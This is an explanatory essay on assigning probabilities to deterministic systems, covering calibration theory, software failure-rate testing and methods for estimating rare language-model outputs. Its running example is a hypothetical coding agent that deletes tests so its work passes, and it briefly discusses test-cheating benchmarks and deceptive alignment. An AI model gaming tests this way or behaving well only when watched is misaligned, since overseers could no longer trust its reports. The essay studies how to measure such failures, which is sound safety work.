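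He then works in the other direction, starting with a forecaster who already has a probability for each individual case and asking what the frequencies must look like if her forecasts are any good. The weakest requirement is that her average forecast matches the overall frequency. If it rains every second day, she can meet this requirement by always saying 50%. She also passes the usual test of calibration, since it rains on half the days for which she says 50%. But she fails if someone checks the odd days separately.

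Dawid therefore requires the averages to match on every subset of cases that someone could select using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this requirement, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the cases go on. The information then determines the probabilities, so nobody has to choose a reference class separately.

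For the coding agent, a forecaster who knows only whether a file is legacy code must say 1.5% for legacy files and 0.005% for the rest. A second forecaster, who also knows how fast the tests are, must use the four rates in the table. A third, who has the file and can run the agent, must say 0 or 1. These forecasts are consistent with each other. Over the 10,000 legacy files, all three forecasters' probabilities average 1.5%, with the third giving 1 for 150 files and 0 for the other 9,850. Dawid concludes that people can properly use probabilities between 0 and 1 for a system they believe is deterministic, as long as they don't know the details that determine the result.

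The result has serious limits. It holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change any finite number of her forecasts and still pass. No general method is guaranteed to produce such forecasts for every possible sequence of events. The probabilities also depend on the forecaster's information, and Dawid himself says "there are no such things" as objective individual risks.

He does see a use for deliberately leaving information out. Forecasts based on a few simple facts are easier to check, and a law could specify which facts courts should use to assess a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Similarly, a company and its customers could agree to report deletion rates by type of file, knowing that finer categories exist.

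### Matching many classes at once

No finite amount of data can check every subset that Dawid's requirement covers. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask for something more practical. Choose a collection of classes in advance, and require the forecasts to match the frequencies on all of them. In Roth and Tolbert's version, a forecast f is ε-consistent with a class S if

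|average of f over S − frequency of the event in S| ≤ ε.

A predictor f is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is ε-consistent with every class in the collection. The classes can overlap and can depend on the forecasts themselves, as in "all files to which f gives 1.5%".

Such forecasts always exist if the classes are large enough. A simple way to find them is to start with any forecast, look for a class where the average is wrong, and shift all the forecasts in that class by the size of the error. For example, if the engineer starts with 0.02% for every file and the true rate on legacy code is 1.5%, she adds 1.48 percentage points to her forecast for each legacy file.

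Each shift improves the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result (1 for a deletion, 0 for none). If the class makes up a share μ of all cases and the error is d, the score falls by μd², here 0.01 × 0.0148², or about 0.000002. If μ is instead the share of the smallest class, each shift lowers the score by at least με². Since the score can't go below zero, the process must stop after at most 1/(με²) shifts.

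Roth and Tolbert argue that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem. They accept that statistical tools alone cannot solve it in general for a single individual. But two forecasters who often disagree by a lot cannot both be well supported by the data, because the cases on which they disagree form a new reference class, and the outcomes in that class are evidence against at least one of them.

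Suppose Ann bases her forecasts on legacy code and Ben bases his on slow tests. On the 10,000 legacy files, Ann's forecasts are higher and average 1.5%, which is the true rate. Ben's average about 0.32%, so he has to revise. On the 16,000 other files with slow tests, Ben forecasts 0.8% and Ann forecasts 0.005%. The true rate is 0.19%, so both have to revise. Two averages that differ by more than ε cannot both be within ε/2 of the same frequency. Each correction improves Ann's or Ben's Brier score, so after a limited number of rounds their forecasts differ by at most ε on all but a share ε of the cases.

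This works well for common events. With ε = 0.05, 95% confidence and fairly good initial forecasts, about 34,000 examples are enough. But at that tolerance, forecasts of 0 and 3.25% count as agreeing, so by this standard Ann and Ben never disagreed. By the same formula, resolving differences of 0.01 percentage points requires roughly four trillion examples, but there are only a million files. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so a particular problem may need far less data. Still, the argument offers little reassurance about behaviour as rare as the agent's.

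Multicalibration also protects against shifts in the mix of code, and this advantage matters more here. Forecasts that are right on both legacy code and everything else stay right on average when the share of legacy code rises from 1% to 20%. This protection covers only the classes in the collection. If nearly all the new customers' legacy files have slow tests, a forecast of 1.5% will be too low by about half.

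### Forecasts that an auditor cannot refute

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from an auditor and not from a list of classes. Imagine an auditor who receives a task file with a label that reads "deleted" or "kept". The label is either the agent's real result or one that the forecaster made up, by drawing at random with her own forecast as the probability. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no auditor A in some chosen group can tell the difference by more than ε:

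|P(A accepts a file with its real label) − P(A accepts a file with a made-up label)| ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. An auditor may see only the files and labels, see the forecasts for those files as well, request forecasts for any file, or read the forecaster's code. The second level is essentially multicalibration, and the first is a weaker version of it. At these two levels, a forecaster needs only moderately more computing power than the auditors. At the higher levels it can need enormously more, and under standard assumptions about hard computing problems, no efficient forecaster can pass even simple auditors' tests in some cases. Dwork and colleagues take this as a reason to let auditors query the risk-scoring programs that courts use, since past predictions alone allow only weaker tests.

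Their definition explicitly allows the world to be deterministic. Suppose half of all cases are certain to turn out one way and half the other, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. Then 1/2 is the best forecast any such observer can make for each case. A random model can therefore imitate a deterministic world so well that observers with limited computing power can't tell the two apart. This is the reverse of a pseudo-random number generator, which uses a deterministic program to imitate randomness. The random model can still be wrong about every case, as it is in this example, where it gives 1/2 and each true probability is 0 or 1.

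A forecast can withstand tests by observers with more computing power than the forecaster. Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators* that every yes-or-no function has a simulator that polynomially larger distinguishers cannot reliably tell apart from the function. But if those distinguishers can compute the function, the simulator must already be close to it.

### When the forecaster can run the agent

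That last condition matters for AI because a company can usually compute M. A trial run like the engineer's at nine o'clock takes about as much computation as the real one, whereas nobody can run tomorrow's weather in advance.

An auditor who can do this can easily test a label by running the agent on the file and accepting the label if it matches what the agent does. Real labels always match, while made-up labels fail to match at a rate equal to the average of |p − M|, where p is the forecast for a file and M is 1 if the agent deletes the test and 0 if it doesn't. To pass, the forecaster must keep this average below ε, so nearly all the forecasts must be close to 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of auditor in their proofs about hard cases.

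On legacy files, a forecast of 1.5% produces mismatches at a rate of 2 × 0.015 × 0.985, or about 3%. Across all files, a forecast of 0.02% produces them at a rate of 0.04%, so the test catches that forecast only if ε is very small. With a larger ε, even a forecaster who always says "never" would pass.

Multicalibration also requires forecasts of 0 or 1, because anyone who can run the agent can identify the class "files on which the agent deletes the test", and the forecasts on that class must average 1. In *Practical foundations for probability*, Höltgen (2024) likewise concludes that forecasts must be exactly 0 or 1 if they are to correctly predict the total payoff of every possible combination of choices.

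So none of these methods supports a probability of 1.5% for a file that the engineer already has and can test. They do allow such a number when she can't see the file yet, because she can't run the agent without an input. They also allow it when the agent samples with an unknown seed. A trial run then gives her only one draw, and many runs let her estimate the file's elicitation probability, which may be 1% rather than 0 or 1. If the result depends on how a user replies halfway through, a closed test environment may not reproduce the reply.

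The remaining reason is the resources that prediction takes, and Höltgen's account of what probabilities are for helps here. He treats them as outputs of prediction methods, each of which combines a way of describing a case with a way of computing a number. Different methods give different numbers, but he suggests that this need not be a problem as long as the numbers correctly predict how many events will occur in the groups that affect someone's decisions.

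Suppose the agent makes one pass through all million files. Having a person review its work on a file costs 1 unit and always catches a deletion, while a missed deletion costs 200 units. Reviewing a file is worthwhile when the probability of a deletion is above 1/200, or 0.5%.

- With a forecast of 0.02% for everything, the company reviews nothing and loses 200 × 200 = 40,000 units.
- With separate forecasts for legacy code, it reviews those 10,000 files and misses 50 deletions, for a total of 20,000.
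- With the four rates in the table, it reviews only the 4,000 legacy files with slow tests and misses 70 deletions, for a total of 18,000.

All three sets of forecasts predict their own totals correctly, but the finer ones lead to better decisions. Suppose the company can also try the agent on a file beforehand for 0.02 units. Trying every file costs 20,000 units, plus 200 for reviewing the bad ones, which is worse than relying on the four rates. Trying only the 26,000 files that are legacy code or have slow tests is much better. The total is then 4,700 units, made up of 520 for the trials, 180 for reviews and 4,000 for the 20 deletions missed elsewhere. Trying the other 974,000 files would cost another 19,480 units and prevent only 4,000 units of damage. For those files, the company does best to act on a probability of 0.002%, even though it could find out what the agent would do with any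 one of them.

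## What the dispute over software failure rates shows

Engineers faced the same problem as the one with the coding agent long before language models existed. Before a nuclear plant relies on a deterministic program to shut down its reactor in an emergency, a regulator wants to know how likely the program is to fail. Some engineers say the question makes no sense for software, because a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Others have been calculating failure probabilities for such programs since the 1970s.

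Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering in London, is one of the main defenders of these calculations. Jensen (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, replies to a message in which Littlewood makes the case for them. Littlewood agrees that "software fails systematically", but argues that the uncertainty lies outside the program, because nobody knows which inputs it will receive or when one that causes a failure will arrive. Its failures in service therefore form a random process, even though the program is deterministic, and engineers can measure them as they measure hardware failures.

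Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, add that people usually don't know which inputs fail either. An engineer with a list of the 200 files on which the coding agent fails still doesn't know which file the next user will send, while the user knows the file but doesn't have the list. Only someone who knew both would give failure a probability of 0 or 1.

### Failure on demand

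Engineers call the input distribution of a program in a particular use its operational profile. A demand is one occasion on which the program has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the total probability of the inputs on which it fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes this as a sum, here in slightly simpler notation:

pfd = Σ_x P_op(x) F(x)

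P_op(x) is the probability of input x under the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Littlewood and Strigini define "input" to include the program's stored state, so that the same input always gives the same output. The probability of failure in one completely specified run is then just F(x), which is either 0 or 1, and any failure probability between 0 and 1 comes from the operational profile.

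For the coding agent, the sum gives the previous section's 0.02% or 0.30%, depending on how much legacy code users send.

Counting a program's faults does not give its probability of failure, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao recalls a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2.

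A test designed to find failures does not by itself show how often a system will fail in use. The cheating rates in ImpossibleBench, for example, would be probabilities of failure on demand only for users who send the same kinds of task in the same proportions.

### Counting trials without a failure

Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) uses an urn to explain how a deterministic program can produce random-looking results. The urn holds one ball for each run in the program's history, labelled with the input and coloured white if the program succeeded or black if it failed. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back. No ball ever changes colour, just as the program never changes its answer to an input, but the colour of the next ball is still uncertain.

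Such draws form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure on each. If that probability is p, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that this would be unlikely, at most some small number α:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is very slightly larger than p, so it is enough to run

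n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

trials without a failure. Since ln 20 is about 3.00 and ln 100 about 4.61, showing that p is below 0.001 takes roughly 3,000 trials for α = 0.05 and 4,600 for α = 0.01.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 461 |
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 4,605 |
| 0.0002 | 14,979 | 23,026 |
| 0.0001 | 29,957 | 46,052 |

Here, "95% confidence" means that a program with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass all 2,996 trials at most 5% of the time. A particular program that passed is not necessarily 95% likely to have a failure probability below 0.001, because that likelihood also depends on how reliable people had reason to think the program was before the test.

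The formula does not include the number of possible inputs. Three thousand trials are as informative about a program with a million inputs as about one with more inputs than there are atoms in the universe, provided the trials are drawn at random from the operational profile.

The calculation still works after a failure. With one failure allowed, it takes about 4,740 trials to have 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.001. But engineers normally repair the fault, which makes it a different program. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the nuclear industry then starts counting trials again from zero.

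### From Sizewell B to aircraft

Sizewell B is a British nuclear power station with a software-based system that shuts the reactor down. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of this system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies, slightly more than the 4,605 in the table, to support a failure probability of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, say the tests eventually showed that the system met this target. The target was modest because the plant also had a hard-wired backup.

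The conditions for a Bernoulli process are unusually easy to meet here. The software restarts from the same state after each shutdown, and real emergencies may be a year apart, so one can hardly affect the next. Engineers know the main kinds of emergency, such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and can estimate how often each occurs. Failures are easy to recognise because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown.

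For a later reactor design, *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, records a proposal to run another 5,000 tests on the equipment itself, and possibly 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. If all 50,000 succeeded, they would support a failure probability of about 0.0001 at 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reports that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a lower failure probability than that for safety-critical software.

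Their 1993 paper is mainly about much stricter targets. The best known, for civil aircraft, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This target is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% probability of at least one such failure in 30 years. But for a program that runs continuously, hours replace trials in the formula, so 95% confidence requires three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy, or 340 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel.

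Littlewood and Strigini show that starting from prior beliefs hardly helps. If an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate, in a precise mathematical sense, then after t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that the program will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). She therefore needs to see a billion hours without a failure before she gives even odds that the program will survive another billion. Someone who is confident from the start can end up confident after a short test, but the test has then contributed almost nothing to that confidence.

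A good development record has similar limits. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable programs in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion of the method should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next program being sufficiently reliable. After ten successes, she should still assign a probability of 1 in 12 to the next program falling short.

Aircraft software may nevertheless be extremely reliable. In the message that Jensen answers, Littlewood estimates that critical systems like those on the Airbus A320 have had about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. But that evidence came from hundreds of millions of flight hours, and a regulator has to decide whether to approve the software before it carries passengers.

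### The counter and the leap day

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the Bernoulli process as a model of software failure. They remark that mechanical engineers who ask for the reliability of a piece of software are rarely satisfied with the answer "1 or 0". They object mainly to the assumption that a program has the same probability of success every time it runs.

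In the first example, a program adds one to a stored counter on every run. The counter has 16 binary digits, so after 65,535 successful runs it goes back to zero and the program produces a wrong output. Someone who put those successes into the formula would have claimed, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability was below 0.00005, when the next run was certain to fail.

Another example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is much evidence about whether one copy will run for two hours.

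Littlewood and Strigini reply that the leap-day example shows a "textbook mistake" in using the method, not a fault in the method. The program's behaviour depends on the date, so testers have to sample from all the dates on which it will run. If they draw dates at random from a four-year cycle, about 4,400 trials would have a 95% probability of finding the fault.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, makes the same point in terms of the operational profile. The date is an input, and every future date lies outside the observed profile. If we know only about the program's past runs, they give no grounds for confidence about its behaviour on new dates.

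Ladkin answers that Daniels and Tudor have not said what counts as a trial of the counter. A trial needs a definite starting state, an input and an outcome. Littlewood and Strigini's 1997 guidelines give two ways to deal with stored state, and they lead to different results here. One is for testers to reset the counter before each trial. The program then never fails, but the testers' claim covers only a program that someone also resets in service.

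They can instead treat the counter's value as part of the input. If all 65,536 possible values are equally likely, the probability of failure is about 0.000015. The 65,535 successful runs were not random draws from this profile. They were like drawing the balls from the urn in numerical order, without replacement, when the last ball is the black one.

Ladkin considers a million trials of one copy of a program to be essentially the same experiment as one trial of each of a million copies. This is right if every trial starts from the same state, as his definition requires. Daniels and Tudor are presumably thinking of programs that slowly fill their memory or accumulate errors, for which the two experiments differ.

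Inputs that nobody has recognised are a more serious problem for the method. Ladkin retells an incident in which experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working because one small component relied on GPS for timing, although the manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS. Nobody would have thought to include GPS reception in an operational profile for that radar.

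Ladkin advises that developers of critical systems must understand exactly what their software takes as input. This is sensible, but it gives a tester no way to check that a list of inputs is complete. Daniels and Tudor are right to worry about this, even if a careful tester would have thought of the inputs in their two examples.

Their alternative is to rely on strict development standards, which they support with nearly 30 years of experience in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is also a statistical argument, but a vaguer one. Ladkin adds the example of a company whose sensors have run for decades without a software failure. A newer safety standard would require the company to rewrite the software for any new safety-critical use, because it was not developed under the standard's rules. The company would have to give up a program with an excellent record for one with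 no record.

Both sides accept that programs are deterministic and that testing cannot show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. They disagree about how often engineers know the profile and control the program's state well enough to calculate a failure probability for the next demand.

### Failing inputs come in blocks

A mean failure rate can also hide how long a program is likely to run before it fails. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied 30 faults in two programs written for the same reactor-shutdown task. He mapped the inputs that triggered each fault and found that they formed solid regions in all 30 cases. The method of arbitrary functions requires failing inputs to lie in thin, evenly spread bands instead.

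He attributes the regions to how such programs calculate. A typical mistake, such as a wrong boundary between two formulas, affects a whole range of intermediate values. If the earlier calculations are smooth, the inputs that produce those values also lie together. The programs were fairly simple, and many of the faults were large and had already been caught by developers, so faults that survive into service may differ.

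When Bishop's team fed the programs independent random inputs, the times between failures fitted a constant probability of failure. The team then changed each input by a small random step at a time, which is closer to how temperatures and pressures behave in a real plant. The mean failure rate stayed much the same, but failures came in bursts with long gaps between them. Just after a failure, the inputs are still close to the region that causes failures and may easily re-enter it. The longer the program runs without failing, the further the inputs are likely to be from that region.

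In one simulation, the bad region filled 10% of the input space and each step covered at most 3% of the range. The program ran for an average of over 100 cycles between failures, where the average would have been nine with independent inputs. After a long enough run without a failure, the expected time to the next failure was more than 5,000 cycles.

This could badly mislead a tester. At that stage, a run of 3,000 successful cycles would be more likely than not. Someone who counted those cycles as independent trials would claim a failure probability below 0.001, even though a tenth of all inputs fail.

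Larger steps make failures more frequent, because the inputs cross the space sooner. Bishop notes that an aircraft's software may therefore work well in level flight but fail during an aborted landing, when conditions change quickly and the pilot needs it most. He also suggests that testers could take larger steps than normal and scale up the survival times they observe, as long as the steps are not so large that they jump over a bad region.

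The order of inputs matters for the coding agent too. Suppose many users each send it 100 files, drawn independently from the million, with every file equally likely. About 2.0% of users will see at least one deleted test. Suppose instead that each user works on only one of the four kinds of file in the previous section's table, and that each kind makes up the same share of all files sent as before. The overall rate is still 0.02%, but only about 1.0% of users see a deletion, and those who do see two on average. In this second case, a user who has just lost a test has good reason to check the next few files carefully.

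### Learned systems and agents with memory

The conditions for statistical testing have hardly changed. EDF Energy (2024) still asks for random tests from an operational profile, runs that do not affect each other, and a checker that detects every failure. Researchers have applied the same ideas to machine learning. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), for example, measures an image classifier by its probability of misclassifying the next random input. This is the earlier sum written as an integral. According to the paper, methods for traditional software overlook the many dimensions of machine-learning systems' inputs and the systems' sensitivity to small changes.

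In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. They assume that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, and say that agents with memory need a fundamentally different reliability model.

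For example, suppose a coding agent that keeps notes between tasks deletes a test, sees the remaining tests pass, and writes down that this solved the problem. If it reads the note before its next task, it becomes more likely to delete another test. Three thousand trials with the notes wiped each time would not reveal this effect, just as resetting the counter hides its fault.

As before, the company can either wipe the notes in service as well, which loses whatever made them useful, or treat a whole project as one trial. If a project has 100 tasks, 3,000 trials require 300,000 tasks. Zhao also favours complete missions as the unit for agents, and would count harmful actions along the way as possible failures even if the final answer is correct. He leaves a full method for agents to later work.

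Repeated runs of a system may not be independent trials, even if the system has no memory. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages about nine chemical substances and list the hazard codes. Each model saw each page ten times. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, failed 30 times, on all ten runs for each of three substances. GPT-5-mini never failed in 90 runs. Counting those runs as 90 independent trials gave estimates of its failure probability of up to 3.6%, depending on the starting assumptions, while counting them as nine trials, one per substance, gave estimates of up to 33.5%.

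The second treatment is better for learning about other substances. Running a deterministic model again on the same input produces the same output, so it adds no information. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also models each run as an independent Bernoulli trial. That is reasonable for repeated runs of one prompt with fresh seeds, which estimate the prompt's elicitation probability, but those runs cannot replace a sample of different prompts.

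Tunctürk and colleagues also combined the three models by majority vote. The vote corrected 36 of 37 individual failures, but the evidence did not show that voting was better than using GPT-5-mini alone. The remaining failure occurred when a server error removed one model's answer and the other two answers differed. Their model of the system had left out this situation, much as the radar's makers had left out GPS.

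The operational profile is hard to specify for a language model. Zhao splits it into the tasks users bring and the ways they word each task. Zhao reports that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy at 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The failure rate therefore depends on the mix of questions, just as GPT-5's cheating rate depended on the mix of repairs and puzzles.

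Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out how much a wrong profile can cost. Divide the inputs into classes, let pᵢ be the share of class i in real use, and let nᵢ be the number of failure-free tests on it. A cautious upper bound on the failure probability is then

max over i of (pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If the coding agent passes 3,000 tests on evenly drawn files, about 30 of which are legacy code, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. For users who send 20% legacy code, the bound rises to 2%. The company could avoid most of this increase by running extra tests on legacy files, which takes much less testing than repeating the whole test for every possible mix.

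No choice of classes helps against someone who searches for failures. Jensen, who worked on military systems, objected to Littlewood that failures in combat depend on each other and on what an opponent does, so treating them as random leaves out too much. His objection is fair for language models that face attackers. Zhao says that attackers adapt to a system's defences and need not follow any operational profile, and he would assess security separately.

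Checking for failures is also harder than at Sizewell B, because judging whether an answer is misleading may need a person or another model. If the checker misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently successful trials support an upper bound of 0.002 on the failure probability, rather than 0.001. If it wrongly reports a failure in one trial in 1,000, even a perfect system would pass all 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time, unless someone reviewed the reports.

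Finally, a test result applies only to the version that the testers used. For a language model service, Zhao says that version includes the weights, the operator's instructions, the decoding settings, the retrieved documents, the filters and the routing of requests. Customers often cannot hold all of these constant. Tunctürk and colleagues, for instance, used the general names GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which do not identify a dated version.

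Repairs cause more trouble for learned systems than for ordinary programs. An engineer who corrects one line of a shutdown program can often argue that most of the code behaves as before, although Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even a small fix can introduce a worse fault. A developer who retrains the coding agent to stop deleting tests changes weights that affect everything else it does. The old failure-free trials are then weak evidence about the new agent, and the developer has to start counting again from zero unless some other argument shows that the new agent is at least as reliable.

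## Estimating rare behaviour from samples and from weights

To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, testers must run it about three billion times without a failure. Some AI failures may need to be that rare, because people send language models billions of prompts a day and a bad enough failure would be unacceptable even once. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to estimate small probabilities from far fewer runs, or from the weights without running the model.

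### The quantity to estimate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the target as

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

D is an exactly specified input distribution, M is a deterministic model, and C is a rule that gives 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The probability that C gives 1 for M's output on an input drawn from D is again the probability of failure on demand, with D as the operational profile. Once someone has chosen D, M and C, this probability is a definite number, whether or not anyone can compute it.

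C can be complicated as long as it is exact. To define "writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and checking whether the reply ends with "YES". The probability is then definite, but it depends partly on GPT-4's judgement.

Suppose an evaluator draws 65,536 inputs from D and counts how often the behaviour appears. If its probability is 10⁻¹⁰, she will see it at least once in only about one such experiment in 150,000. If it is 10⁻²⁰, she will practically never see it. In general, n samples almost always give a count of zero when the probability is far below 1/n. The zero-failure bound then gives her an upper limit of about 3/n, but she cannot tell from the count whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

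The difference can matter if the inputs change. Suppose D gives every input at least a billionth of that input's probability in deployment. The behaviour can then be at most a billion times as likely in deployment as under D. To guarantee a deployment rate below one in a thousand this way, the evaluator has to show that the behaviour's probability under D is below 10⁻¹².

Wu and Hilton suggest using such a broad distribution to catch deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training. The definition of the behaviour would have to be very strict, or accidental matches on strange inputs would hide the few inputs that matter.

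### Importance sampling

One way to need fewer samples is to draw inputs from a different distribution, in which the behaviour is more common, and correct for the change afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under D, q(x) its probability under the new distribution, and F(x) = C(M(x)). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

Σ_x p(x) F(x) = Σ_x q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, in which each occurrence of the behaviour counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This method, called importance sampling, works only if q gives some probability to every input that can occur under D and produces the behaviour.

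Suppose an engineer suspects that the coding agent has trouble with legacy code. She draws half her test files from the 10,000 legacy files and half from the other 990,000. A particular legacy file now has a probability of 1/20,000 instead of 1/1,000,000, so a deletion there counts 0.02. Any other file has a probability of 1/1,980,000, so a deletion there counts 1.98. The expected result is

(150/20,000) × 0.02 + (50/1,980,000) × 1.98 = 0.00015 + 0.00005 = 0.0002,

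which is the right answer.

If she tested 3,000 evenly drawn files, she would have a 55% probability of seeing no deletions. With the new distribution she can expect about 22 deletions in legacy code, enough for a good estimate of that part of the total. But she has only a 7% probability of drawing any of the 50 bad files elsewhere. Her estimate will usually be near 0.015%, and occasionally a single deletion outside legacy code will add 0.066 percentage points to it. Statisticians call the method unbiased because it is right on average, but in this case a single experiment usually gives an estimate that is too low.

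The ideal q would select only the 200 bad files. Each deletion would then count 0.0002, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But drawing from this q would require already knowing which files are bad, so practical methods approximate it.

### Searching and extrapolating

Wu and Hilton compared four methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, all using greedy decoding. The behaviour was always the model outputting a particular next token. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words and Spanish text, and drew the tokens of each input independently. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, to avoid tuning the methods to it.

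They measured the true probabilities with 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each model and distribution. Each method then had a budget of only 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536. (The "true" values are themselves uncertain at the low end, where a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about four occurrences.)

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling estimates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's score, and samples the helpful ones more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss a target that scores highly only when, for example, the last two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations. It changes one token at a time in a random walk that spends more time on inputs where the target scores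 highly.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or scores on ordinary random inputs and uses it to estimate the probability of behaviour that never appeared in the sample. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and estimates how often the gap would be zero.

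Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the list of numbers from which the model computes its scores into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part from every sample with the second part from every sample. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are large. In 1,000 samples, ten have a large first part and ten have a large second part, but none has both. Among the million combinations, 10 × 10 = 100 have both parts large, which gives an estimate of 0.0001. This estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and if the two are never large together, the true probability is zero.

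Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant, a baseline that stands in for plain sampling. The gradient method did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

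Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work. But before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator worried about an unknown failure would have no such tokens to fit a curve to.

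Importance sampling also has to find examples of the behaviour, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate from extrapolation might also reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

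### Rare answers to one prompt

When a model samples its tokens, even a fixed prompt can have rare outputs, and estimating their elicitation probability is much the same problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. The answers come from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and each harmful one counts

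(probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

Both probabilities are easy to compute because a language model gives a probability for every token of any text. To make the unsafe version, the researchers take the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text.

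Suppose the coding agent's first token is "delete" with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version raises this to 0.5. Each deletion sampled from the unsafe version is weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About half of 500 such samples contain a deletion, so the average is near 0.0001. In 500 ordinary samples, the engineer would have a 95% probability of seeing no deletion.

Long answers make this harder because the ratios multiply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on each of 100 tokens, always in the same direction, the answer's weight changes by a factor of about 130. A few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. To limit this, the researchers can let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and have the original model finish the answer, so the later tokens don't affect the ratio. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each step.

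On 313 harmful requests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to give roughly the same results as 10,000 ordinary samples per request. It also worked for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and made-up facts, with the largest reductions in sample count where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any probability from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². If the unsafe version rarely writes a kind of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives, the estimate will also usually be too low, as it is for the engineer who concentrates on legacy code.

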